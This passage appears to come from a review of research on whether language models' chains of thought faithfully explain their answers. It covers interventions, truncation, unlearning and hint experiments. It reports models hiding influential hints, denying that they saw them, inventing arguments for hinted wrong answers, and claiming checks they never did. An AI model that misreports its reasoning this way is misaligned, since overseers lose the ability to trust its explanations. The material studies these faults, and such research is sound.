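A reading of the model's internal computation is itself an explanation of the model, so it can also be unfaithful. When Claude's account of how it added two numbers conflicts with the attribution graph, we need a reason to trust the graph. If we checked the graph against another reading, we would have to check that one too, and so on.

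Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the connections in their graphs may not exist in the original model, a fault they call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". Their method also doesn't explain what determines which parts of the text the model attends to, so the graph for the cosine problem shows the model working backward from the user's answer but not why it used that answer.

The best reply is that researchers can test a reading without relying on another reading. They use it to predict what the model will write if they change a particular part of its computation, and anyone can then compare the prediction with what the model writes.

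The feature for adding 6 and 9 passed a test like this in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It is also active when the model fills in the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. This result would be unlikely if the feature's label were only a guess.

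Interventions stop the regress, but they leave some doubt about whether the reading is correct. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6 in 36 + 59, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. Some checks can't fail, because the technique forces certain internal effects to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. Two incompatible readings can also both pass the checks, as the two algorithms for XOR did.

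Interventions are better at showing that a step mattered, as Texas did, than at ruling out a step that may be missing from the graph, such as carrying the 1.

Interpreting a network's internal computation is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and a chain of thought can be thousands of words long. Changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes takes much less work and doesn't require interpreting hidden states.

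## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Many researchers test a model's reasoning by editing its chain of thought. They judge faithfulness by causal dependence rather than support, so a chain is faithful only if the model used it to produce its answer. For Mia's rolls, an experimenter could change "24 rolls" to "25 rolls" in the first line of the chain and see whether the model changes its answer from 21 to 22. If $c'$ is the altered chain, the experimenter compares $P_M(y \mid x, c)$ with $P_M(y \mid x, c')$.

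### Stepwise and skip-step reasoning

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, define dependence exactly for a very small task. They trained tiny networks on arithmetic with a prompt $e_1$, one reasoning step $e_2$ and a solution $e_3$:

$$\underbrace{2 \times 9 - 19}_{e_1} \;\to\; \underbrace{18 - 19}_{e_2} \;\to\; \underbrace{96}_{e_3}$$

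The solution is 96 rather than −1 because the numbers wrap around at 97, like hours on a clock. Let $f_1$ be the correct move from $e_1$ to $e_2$, $f_2$ the correct move from $e_2$ to $e_3$, and $f$ the two moves combined.

Under the consistency-based definition, a model that writes $e_2'$ and $e_3'$ is faithful if, for every prompt,

$$e_2' = f_1(e_1) \quad\text{and}\quad e_3' = f_2(f_1(e_1))$$

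A model could satisfy this by getting 96 straight from the prompt and writing "18 − 19" for show. The intervention-based definition is meant to exclude that. The experimenter replaces $e_2$ with a step that doesn't fit the prompt, and looks at the model's solution, $\hat f_2(e_1, e_2)$. There are two extremes:

$$\text{stepwise: } \hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2) \qquad\qquad \text{skip-step: } \hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f(e_1)$$

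If the experimenter changes "18 − 19" to "20 − 19", a stepwise model answers 1 and a skip-step model still answers 96. Perfect faithfulness requires stepwise reasoning and a first step that is always correct. The second requirement makes faithfulness depend partly on correctness, so a model that always took 2 × 9 to be 17, wrote 17 and subtracted 19 from it would fail.

When all the training examples were correct, the networks learned to reason stepwise, although skipping the step would also have fitted the examples perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since $f_2$ takes one operation and $f$ takes two. When they corrupted enough of the reasoning steps in the training data, the networks learned to skip the step, because the prompt now predicted the answer more reliably than the step did.

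One network showed both habits during training, with a mixed phase in between when it answered almost at random if the prompt and the step disagreed. Replacing the step in that phase would usually change the answer, although the network wasn't following the new step. So a changed answer shows that the step had some influence, but to show that the model reasoned from it, the new answer also has to be the one that the altered step implies.

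### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain

The best-known tests on full-size language models come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. In the error test, another model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. The last two columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the points where the chain was cut or corrupted.

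| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The same model depended heavily on its chains for algebra but hardly at all for easy science. Removing the whole chain changed more than 60% of its answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on each of three sets of science questions. Depending on the chains also didn't always make the model more accurate. On LogiQA the chains changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag they lowered it.

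The filler test replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. If chains helped only by giving the network more tokens to compute with, dots should have helped too, but they didn't raise accuracy. The model hadn't been trained to make use of dots, though, which weakens this evidence. In a fourth test, paraphrasing the chains left accuracy about the same, so their exact wording probably didn't carry hidden information that the model used.

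On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the largest model, probably because the largest model could often answer without it. These models are long obsolete, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to distrust any single figure for a model's faithfulness.

### The text in the context and the knowledge in the parameters

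Editing a chain doesn't change the facts stored in a model's parameters. Suppose a model writes that Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona*, so the film's director came from Sweden. An experimenter replaces Bergman with Fellini, and the model still answers Sweden. The model may not have used the chain, but it may also have retrieved Bergman from its parameters, in which case the answer did depend on the fact stated in the original sentence.

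In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) distinguish "contextual faithfulness", the answer's dependence on the written reasoning, from "parametric faithfulness", a match between the written reasoning and the knowledge the model uses from its parameters. To test parametric faithfulness, they split a chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence separately, they adjusted some of the model's parameters to make that sentence less probable, then asked the altered model for an answer without a chain of thought.

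Write $M^{(i)*}$ for the model after it has unlearned step $i$, and $y^{(i)*}$ for its answer. The hard score applies to the whole chain and the soft score to one step:

$$\text{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y^{(i)*} \ne y \text{ for some } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$$

Across four small models and four sets of questions, unlearning a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed the answer more often than having GPT-4o mini insert a mistake into the text. Tests that edit only the text may therefore miss some faithful reasoning.

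Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because the unlearning may fail to remove the knowledge or the model may have a second valid route to the same answer. But the figures could also be too high, because unlearning can damage the model. With Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, unlearning one step changed about 4.3% of answers to other questions in the set. If a chain has five steps and such changes are independent, about 20% of chains would pass by accident ($1 - 0.957^5$), and the reported figure is only 31%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, the same calculation gives 8% against a reported 40%, so that result is much more convincing.

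The unlearning test also measures something different from the text-editing tests. The altered model answers without being given the chain, and the researchers used only questions that the original model answered the same way with and without one. A chain could therefore pass even if the model never used its text, as long as it stated something the model relied on. This means the method can also test explanations written after the answer.

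### When the answer stays the same

Suppose an experimenter changes the first line of Mia's solution to "4 bags of 6 make 25 rolls". The model might continue "25 − 3 = 22". It might write "Wait, 4 × 6 is 24, so 21 are left." Or it might write "25 − 3 = 21" without mentioning the error. The error test counts both of the last two outcomes as signs that the answer did not depend on the chain, but a model that openly corrects the line must have read it.

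Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted such recoveries by hand for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All three models recovered more often when the inserted number was too big by 101 than when it was too big by 1. For GPT-4, the larger errors led to more open corrections and fewer silent ones. For the other two, the increase was mostly in silent recoveries. GPT-4 also recovered most often when the correct number was already in the question or an earlier step.

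Yee and colleagues call the open recoveries faithful and the silent ones unfaithful. "Unfaithful" fits the altered chain in a silent recovery, since "25 − 3 = 21" leaves out whatever turned 25 back into 24. But a silent recovery doesn't show that the original chain was unfaithful, because the model may normally work from its written numbers and go back to the question only when one of them looks wrong.

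A chain can also confirm a first guess. If a model already leans towards 21 and then works through the steps to check, cutting the chain short will leave the answer at 21. People do the same when they add up a bill in their heads and then check the total with a calculator. If the calculator agrees, the total stays the same, but a different result would have made them think again.

A third possibility is that the model would have written the step anyway. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step by restarting the model many times just before it and just after it. If $V$ is the share of restarts before the step that reach the original answer, and $Q$ the share after it, the step's "advantage" is

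$$A = Q - V$$

In one geometry problem, a self-check had zero advantage, while a later, similar-sounding one uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. But a step can also have zero advantage because the model is reliable. When a strong model evaluates a logical expression, it works out each part correctly every time it restarts, so no single step makes success more likely. If it had written a wrong value for one part, though, the answer might have been wrong.

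Du and colleagues make this point but seem to overlook it when they interpret another result. In 61% of a small Qwen model's responses with thinking mode on, the model was already more likely than not at the first step to end up correct, compared with 24% with the mode off. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. The figures show that the model will probably solve them, but it may need its reasoning to do so.

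### Scoring single steps in newer models

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to allow for steps that back each other up. They slightly change the numbers in a step and ask for the answer immediately. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_0$ are the resulting changes in the probability of the original answer, the step's "True-Thinking Score" is

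$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_0|\right)$$

A step that repeats earlier work should have a small $\Delta_1$, but it can have a large $\Delta_0$ if it is enough to recover the answer when the earlier work is wrong. They call steps with scores near zero "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, scored 0.005 or less. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60%.

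Some of these steps may have mattered later. Because the model has to answer right after the step, an early calculation in a long solution can score near zero if the model still needs more steps to reach the answer. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The pruning experiment is better evidence. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from chains by Nemotron3-Super-120B, and the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If each low-scoring step had scored low only because another could replace it, removing so many at once should have lowered accuracy more.

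Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a cheaper test that also works on commercial models. They delete one sentence at a time, and separately present each sentence alone. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer by themselves. The score is

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

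If two of six sentences are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is $0.33 \times 0.83$, or about 0.28. They tested 16 models, including these four, on classifying short film reviews as positive or negative and on school mathematics.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
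| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces genuine reasoning, but there are several reasons to doubt this. The prompt still contains the review when the model sees only one sentence of its reasoning, so GPT-5.4's 98.2% may only mean that it can classify a short review. o4-mini's 1.6% is far below the roughly 50% that random guessing between two answers would give. The program that extracts answers probably often failed to find one in o4-mini's replies. If it counted those failures as changed answers, it also inflated the model's necessity. An extraction error did inflate necessity elsewhere in the study, and correcting it lowered Claude's necessity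 on news topics from 73% to 3.5%.

Redundancy is a problem here too. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences that all pointed to a negative verdict, so deleting one still left the others and the review itself. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with $k$ independent routes to the answer, necessity is at most $1/k$, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies at most 1,000. Two routes are enough to explain a necessity of zero, because if the experimenter breaks either one, the other still leads to the answer.

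Their comparisons within a single model are more useful. Only 3% of Claude's sentences were necessary when they wrote reviews with one clear cue, compared with 35% when the reviews mixed praise and criticism. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 8% to 28%. As in the 2023 tests, the models seem to depend more on their reasoning when the answer isn't obvious.

### Testing the tests

All these methods need cases where someone already knows which explanation is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by changing what a model treats as true. One version of the model treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is then faithful for the first version but not for the second.

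A good metric should give the model's own explanation the higher score. The share of pairs in which it does so is its "diagnosticity":

$$D(F) = \frac{\text{pairs in which } F \text{ scores the faithful explanation higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics, including truncation, inserted errors, filler and paraphrase, on two models and four tasks. Random scores would give about 0.5. The filler test reached 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.28 with Gemma 2 9B. Paraphrase was the most consistent metric. It was above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, but significantly so in only five, and never higher than 0.61. On questions that needed several facts, no metric did significantly better than chance.

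The benchmark has weaknesses. Yes-or-no metrics score close to zero partly because a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava measured changes in probability instead, the truncation test's score rose from 0.03 to 0.75 on fact-checking with Qwen. On the analogy task, their own check suggests that attempts to change the models' beliefs often failed, so the "faithful" label may be wrong there.

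A more basic reason for the poor results is that most of these metrics test whether the text in the context changes the answer, whereas the benchmark's labels depend on what the model believes. A model that believes Rihanna is a researcher could still change its answer because of a sentence in its context that calls her a lawyer. Low diagnosticity therefore shows that dependence on the text is a poor guide to whether the text gives the model's own reason, not that the tests fail to detect that dependence.

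### Support and dependence come apart

In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The share with at least four is therefore 7.2%, which is option D. The inserted error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, wrote that the answer was therefore C, 4.67%, and chose C. The answer depended on the chain, but the chain doesn't justify it, because 6% doesn't support 4.67% and the nearest option was still 7.2%.

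Zhao and colleagues found the opposite case when they changed numbers early in a chain but left a correct later self-check unchanged. The model gave a wrong answer despite the check. In another chain, a similar check led the model back to the right answer. A reader who judged only whether each check was sound would have approved both.

Larger samples gave similar results. Tutek and colleagues had people rate how well 100 reasoning steps supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how far the answer's probability fell when the model unlearned the step. Du and colleagues trained language models to identify, from the text alone, which steps had a large advantage. In correct solutions to problems like those in training, only 8% to 16% of the models' most confident picks were right, though the measurements were precise enough for about 72% to be right. The models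 did far better on solutions with wrong answers, perhaps because the step that states a wrong answer is easy to spot.

Dependence can't simply replace support in the older definition, because it doesn't concern what the words mean. The program that adds 10 to every Catalan number depends completely on a list that would mislead a reader. An explanation written after the answer fails any test of whether the answer depends on it, even if the explanation is true. And a chain that the answer does depend on may still omit another influence, such as a hint in the prompt.

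## Whether leaving something out makes an explanation unfaithful

Nobody calls a summary unfaithful just because it leaves out most of its source. Yet the main criticism of language models' explanations is that they leave things out. Typically, a cue in the prompt changes a model's answer, and the explanation gives other reasons without mentioning the cue.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, would class this as a failure of "explanatory faithfulness". They use "causal faithfulness" for whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

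### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint experiment in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority, to the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

Young's own version, with 12 open-weight reasoning models, has four steps:

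1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. If the new answer differs from the first and matches the hint, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
4. For these cases only, a classifier checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of answers influenced by the hint whose chain of thought acknowledges it. For example, the hint may be a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, that the model chose C in an earlier conversation, that the grading program counts C as correct, or that someone found C through unauthorized access to the answer key. Another hint places C in fake metadata.

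The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which compares the hint to a note slipped to a student before an exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying hints, including ones that involved unauthorized access, Claude mentioned them 41% of the time and R1 19%. The models weren't leaving hints out just to be brief, because the chains that omitted them were substantially longer on average than the chains that mentioned them.

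Anthropic's researchers expected models to mention hints more often if training taught them to rely on their reasoning. When they trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, the rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a case for the wrong answer. For example, a model asked what increases cancer risk might see a hint for "fish" and argue at length that fish increases the risk.

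These were artificial quizzes, and the models didn't need a chain of thought to answer them. Anthropic's researchers note that on harder tasks, a model may have to write down its real reasons.

Young found much higher acknowledgment rates, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Neither figure is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1, because Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies judged acknowledgment differently, and the model may have changed between the studies.

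Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints about unauthorized access, but only 35.5% of those about an earlier conversation. Some answers in the second group may have changed only because answers vary between runs, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. When Young's only change was to move the target option to position A, 186 of about 6,000 answers switched to it. If as many switched by chance with the earlier-conversation hint, they would make up nearly 30% of the 650 cases counted as influenced by it.

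Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, people who see only the final answer will seldom learn about the hint.

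*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer. Such a denial is false, so it is unfaithful by any definition. It is harder to say whether an explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

### Omissions without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for causes that models left out of their explanations when answering ordinary questions. They gave 15 leading models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

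Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200. One chain correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But the model also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200, and one of those chains gave the reason that places on different continents aren't meaningfully south of each other.

The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

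- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on that kind of comparison in general.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one where this leaning favoured the wrong answer.

In that case, the explanations leave out the leaning that caused the answers. The rates ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. They are far lower than the failure rates in the hint experiments, partly because they are percentages of all pairs, while hint studies count only answers that a hint changed.

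Arcuschin and colleagues consider another explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. In the median model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, which faulty recall could produce. But in 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts and switched arguments. Probes also detected some of the leaning in the models' hidden states before the reasoning began. The evidence for an unmentioned bias is therefore good for some pairs and weaker for the rest.

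The same study found a different fault in answers to hard mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, had to find every $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. Its answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but the chain contains no such examination. An open guess would have been bad mathematics but could have been an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. This chain instead adds a claim of work that the model doesn't seem to have done, so its fault isn't an omission.

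### Counting false mentions as well as omissions

A hint test can't detect when an explanation cites something that didn't influence the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that covers both this fault and omission. It compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with the ones that actually were.

In their opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

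To measure a concept's actual influence, Matton and colleagues change it and compare the model's answers. If $C$ is the concept, $x$ the original question and $x'$ a version with a different value of $C$, the causal effect is

$$CE(x, C) = \operatorname*{average}_{x'} \; D_{KL}\big(P_M(y \mid x') \,\|\, P_M(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 if they are identical. The explanation-implied effect, $EE(x, C)$, is the share of explanations, for the original and the changed questions, that imply $C$ affected the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

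$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \operatorname{corr}(CE, EE)$$

The measure ranges from −1 to 1. Matton and colleagues applied it to questions that Turpin and colleagues had designed to elicit stereotyped answers from models. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent.

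| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: implied | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o's explanations have both faults. They always cite what the men were doing, which hardly mattered, and never cite their wealth, which mattered most. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the question, but once the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man asking for help. The hidden influence wasn't simple prejudice, since the mention of wealth seems to have made GPT-4o cautious, probably because of safety training.

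Over 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The margins of error overlap widely, so the order could easily be different. The score is also a correlation, so it doesn't measure how often the explanations mention any concept. If only one concept affected the answers, and the explanations cited it 2% of the time and the others never, the score would be a perfect 1, even though 98% of the explanations would leave out the cause.

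### Precision and recall

Siegel and colleagues had the same idea about single words. An older test inserts a word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. A model could pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers to common-sense questions, it left out the influential word only 24.1% of the time, its best result among three tasks. But its explanations mentioned words that had no effect almost as often as words that did.

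Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between influence and mention. For each inserted word, $I$ is how far the word shifted the probabilities of the answers, and $M$ is 1 if the explanation contains the word and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}(I, M)$$

Llama 2 70B scored only 0.083 on the common-sense questions but 0.411 on an entailment task, where it left out more of the influential words (29.3%).

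A later paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), simplified $I$ to 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. An explanation then works like a classifier that sorts words by whether they affected the answer, so we can judge it by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the words it mentions that affected the answer, and recall is the share of the words that affected the answer that it mentions.

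Suppose the owner of the shop that uses a model to decide on refunds runs 100 tests, each adding one remark to a request, and 20 of the remarks change the decision. The table compares four styles of explanation.

| Style | Mentions of the 20 that mattered | Mentions of the 80 that didn't | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15 | 5 | 75% | 75% | 0.69 |
| Terse | 5 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 0.46 |
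| Wordy | 20 | 30 | 40% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Repeats the whole prompt | 20 | 80 | 20% | 100% | 0 |

(The last correlation is strictly undefined, because $M$ never varies, but it makes sense to count it as 0.)

The hint experiment measures only recall, so it would rank the explanations that repeat the whole prompt above the balanced ones. The span definition of faithfulness for summaries is closer to precision, because it applies only to what the text includes. The terse explanations are perfect by that standard, although they leave out 15 of the 20 remarks that changed a decision. Much of the disagreement about omission comes from using the word "faithfulness" for both standards.

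The correlation takes both into account but doesn't show which one is low. The terse and wordy explanations get similar scores for opposite faults. Siegel and colleagues point out that the correlation also depends on how many of the tested factors matter. If the owner ran 1,000 tests and still only 20 remarks changed the decision, the balanced style would score 0.36 instead of 0.69, even if it mentioned influential and irrelevant remarks at the same rates as before.

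Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were generally more faithful on all the measures. However, these measures check only whether the word appears in the explanation, so an explanation with the sentence "the word 'greyish' made no difference" would count as mentioning it.

### Training models to mention what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned this measure into a training target. In an example of theirs, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model says this was to be helpful. If the researchers add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now says it was to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention "secretly". If the answer doesn't change, it should leave the word out. The model earns a reward of 1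 when mention and influence agree:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Half of the training examples contained an influential insertion, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

For random inserted words, the correlation rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. For inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, Cheah and colleagues report 0.66 and 0.61. But they give the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a copying error.

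Another method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models improved a lot at this, but they still didn't mention the influential words in their explanations. So a model may be able to detect an influence and still leave it out of its explanation.

Some of the gains may come from changes in the model's decisions rather than better explanations, because Cheah and colleagues labelled insertions as influential based on the untrained model's answers and never updated the labels. The training also carried over poorly between types of insertion. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18 on opinions, but Qwen3 8B showed no such transfer. Poor transfer is a problem if the aim is to get models to disclose influences that nobody thought to plant.

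### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. The computation behind an answer is spread across a whole network, so any verbal account has to condense it and leave parts out. When they repeated the experiment with three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought omitted the hint in every setting. With two larger models, the figure was as low as 65%.

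Many of the failed chains passed other tests. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of those that could be checked passed the unlearning test, and some chains from every model passed a version of the filler test. But passing shows only that something in the chain mattered, not that the chain gave the reason the answer changed.

Zaman and Srivastava also looked at what happens when a model explains itself repeatedly. If $n$ sampled answers follow the hint and $c$ of their chains mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen chains does so is

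$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the hint about a Stanford professor, this reached about 90% for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. More samples made little difference for any of the three when the hint was fake metadata or black squares marking the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning in every run, but that the model only sometimes mentions it.

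The measure could reach about 90% even if most chains left out the hint. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time, but a user, who normally reads only one explanation, would see it mentioned just 13% of the time. The measure also has to rise with $k$ if the model ever mentions the hint, though it will look flat if the chance is tiny. The different curves therefore don't show that one hint leads to incomplete explanations and the others to unfaithful ones.

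Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt and a chain. The original prompt and chain are $x$ and $c$, and $x_h$ and $c_h$ are the versions with the hint:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad\qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The indirect effect measures the influence of the chain alone, because the prompt no longer contains the hint. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. So these chains affected the answers and weren't purely after-the-fact justifications.

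But such a chain can still mislead. If a hint for "fish" leads a model to write one-sided arguments against fish, the reader sees the arguments but not that the hint prompted them.

The labels on individual chains are also unreliable. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These errors nearly cancel in the total, since 100 reported mentions would correspond to about 116 real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

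One argument against omissions is that readers draw false conclusions from them. Suppose a model approves a refund for a kettle bought 10 days ago and explains, "The purchase is within the 30-day limit." The statement is true, but if the manager's preference decided the refund, the shop's owner will wrongly expect the model to refuse one after 40 days. Matton and colleagues make a similar assumption about readers when they treat an explanation that doesn't mention gender as implying that gender made no difference. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include every critical cause for the same reason.

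Keeping an explanation short is a good reason to leave out most causes, but a poor one for leaving out the hint. The experiment includes only cases where the model gave a different answer without the hint, so the rest of the question wasn't enough to produce the new answer. Lack of space is also an unconvincing reason, because Anthropic found that the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did.

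It seems best to judge explanations by the stricter guidelines for summaries, which count an omission as a fault if it misleads. An explanation that leaves out a minor influence is incomplete, but one that leaves out the decisive influence misleads readers about why the model chose one option over the other, even if every sentence in it is true. A chain of thought that a model writes only to solve a problem is not meant to explain the model's choice, so the omission does harm when someone reads the chain as an explanation.

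### What counts as mentioning a hint

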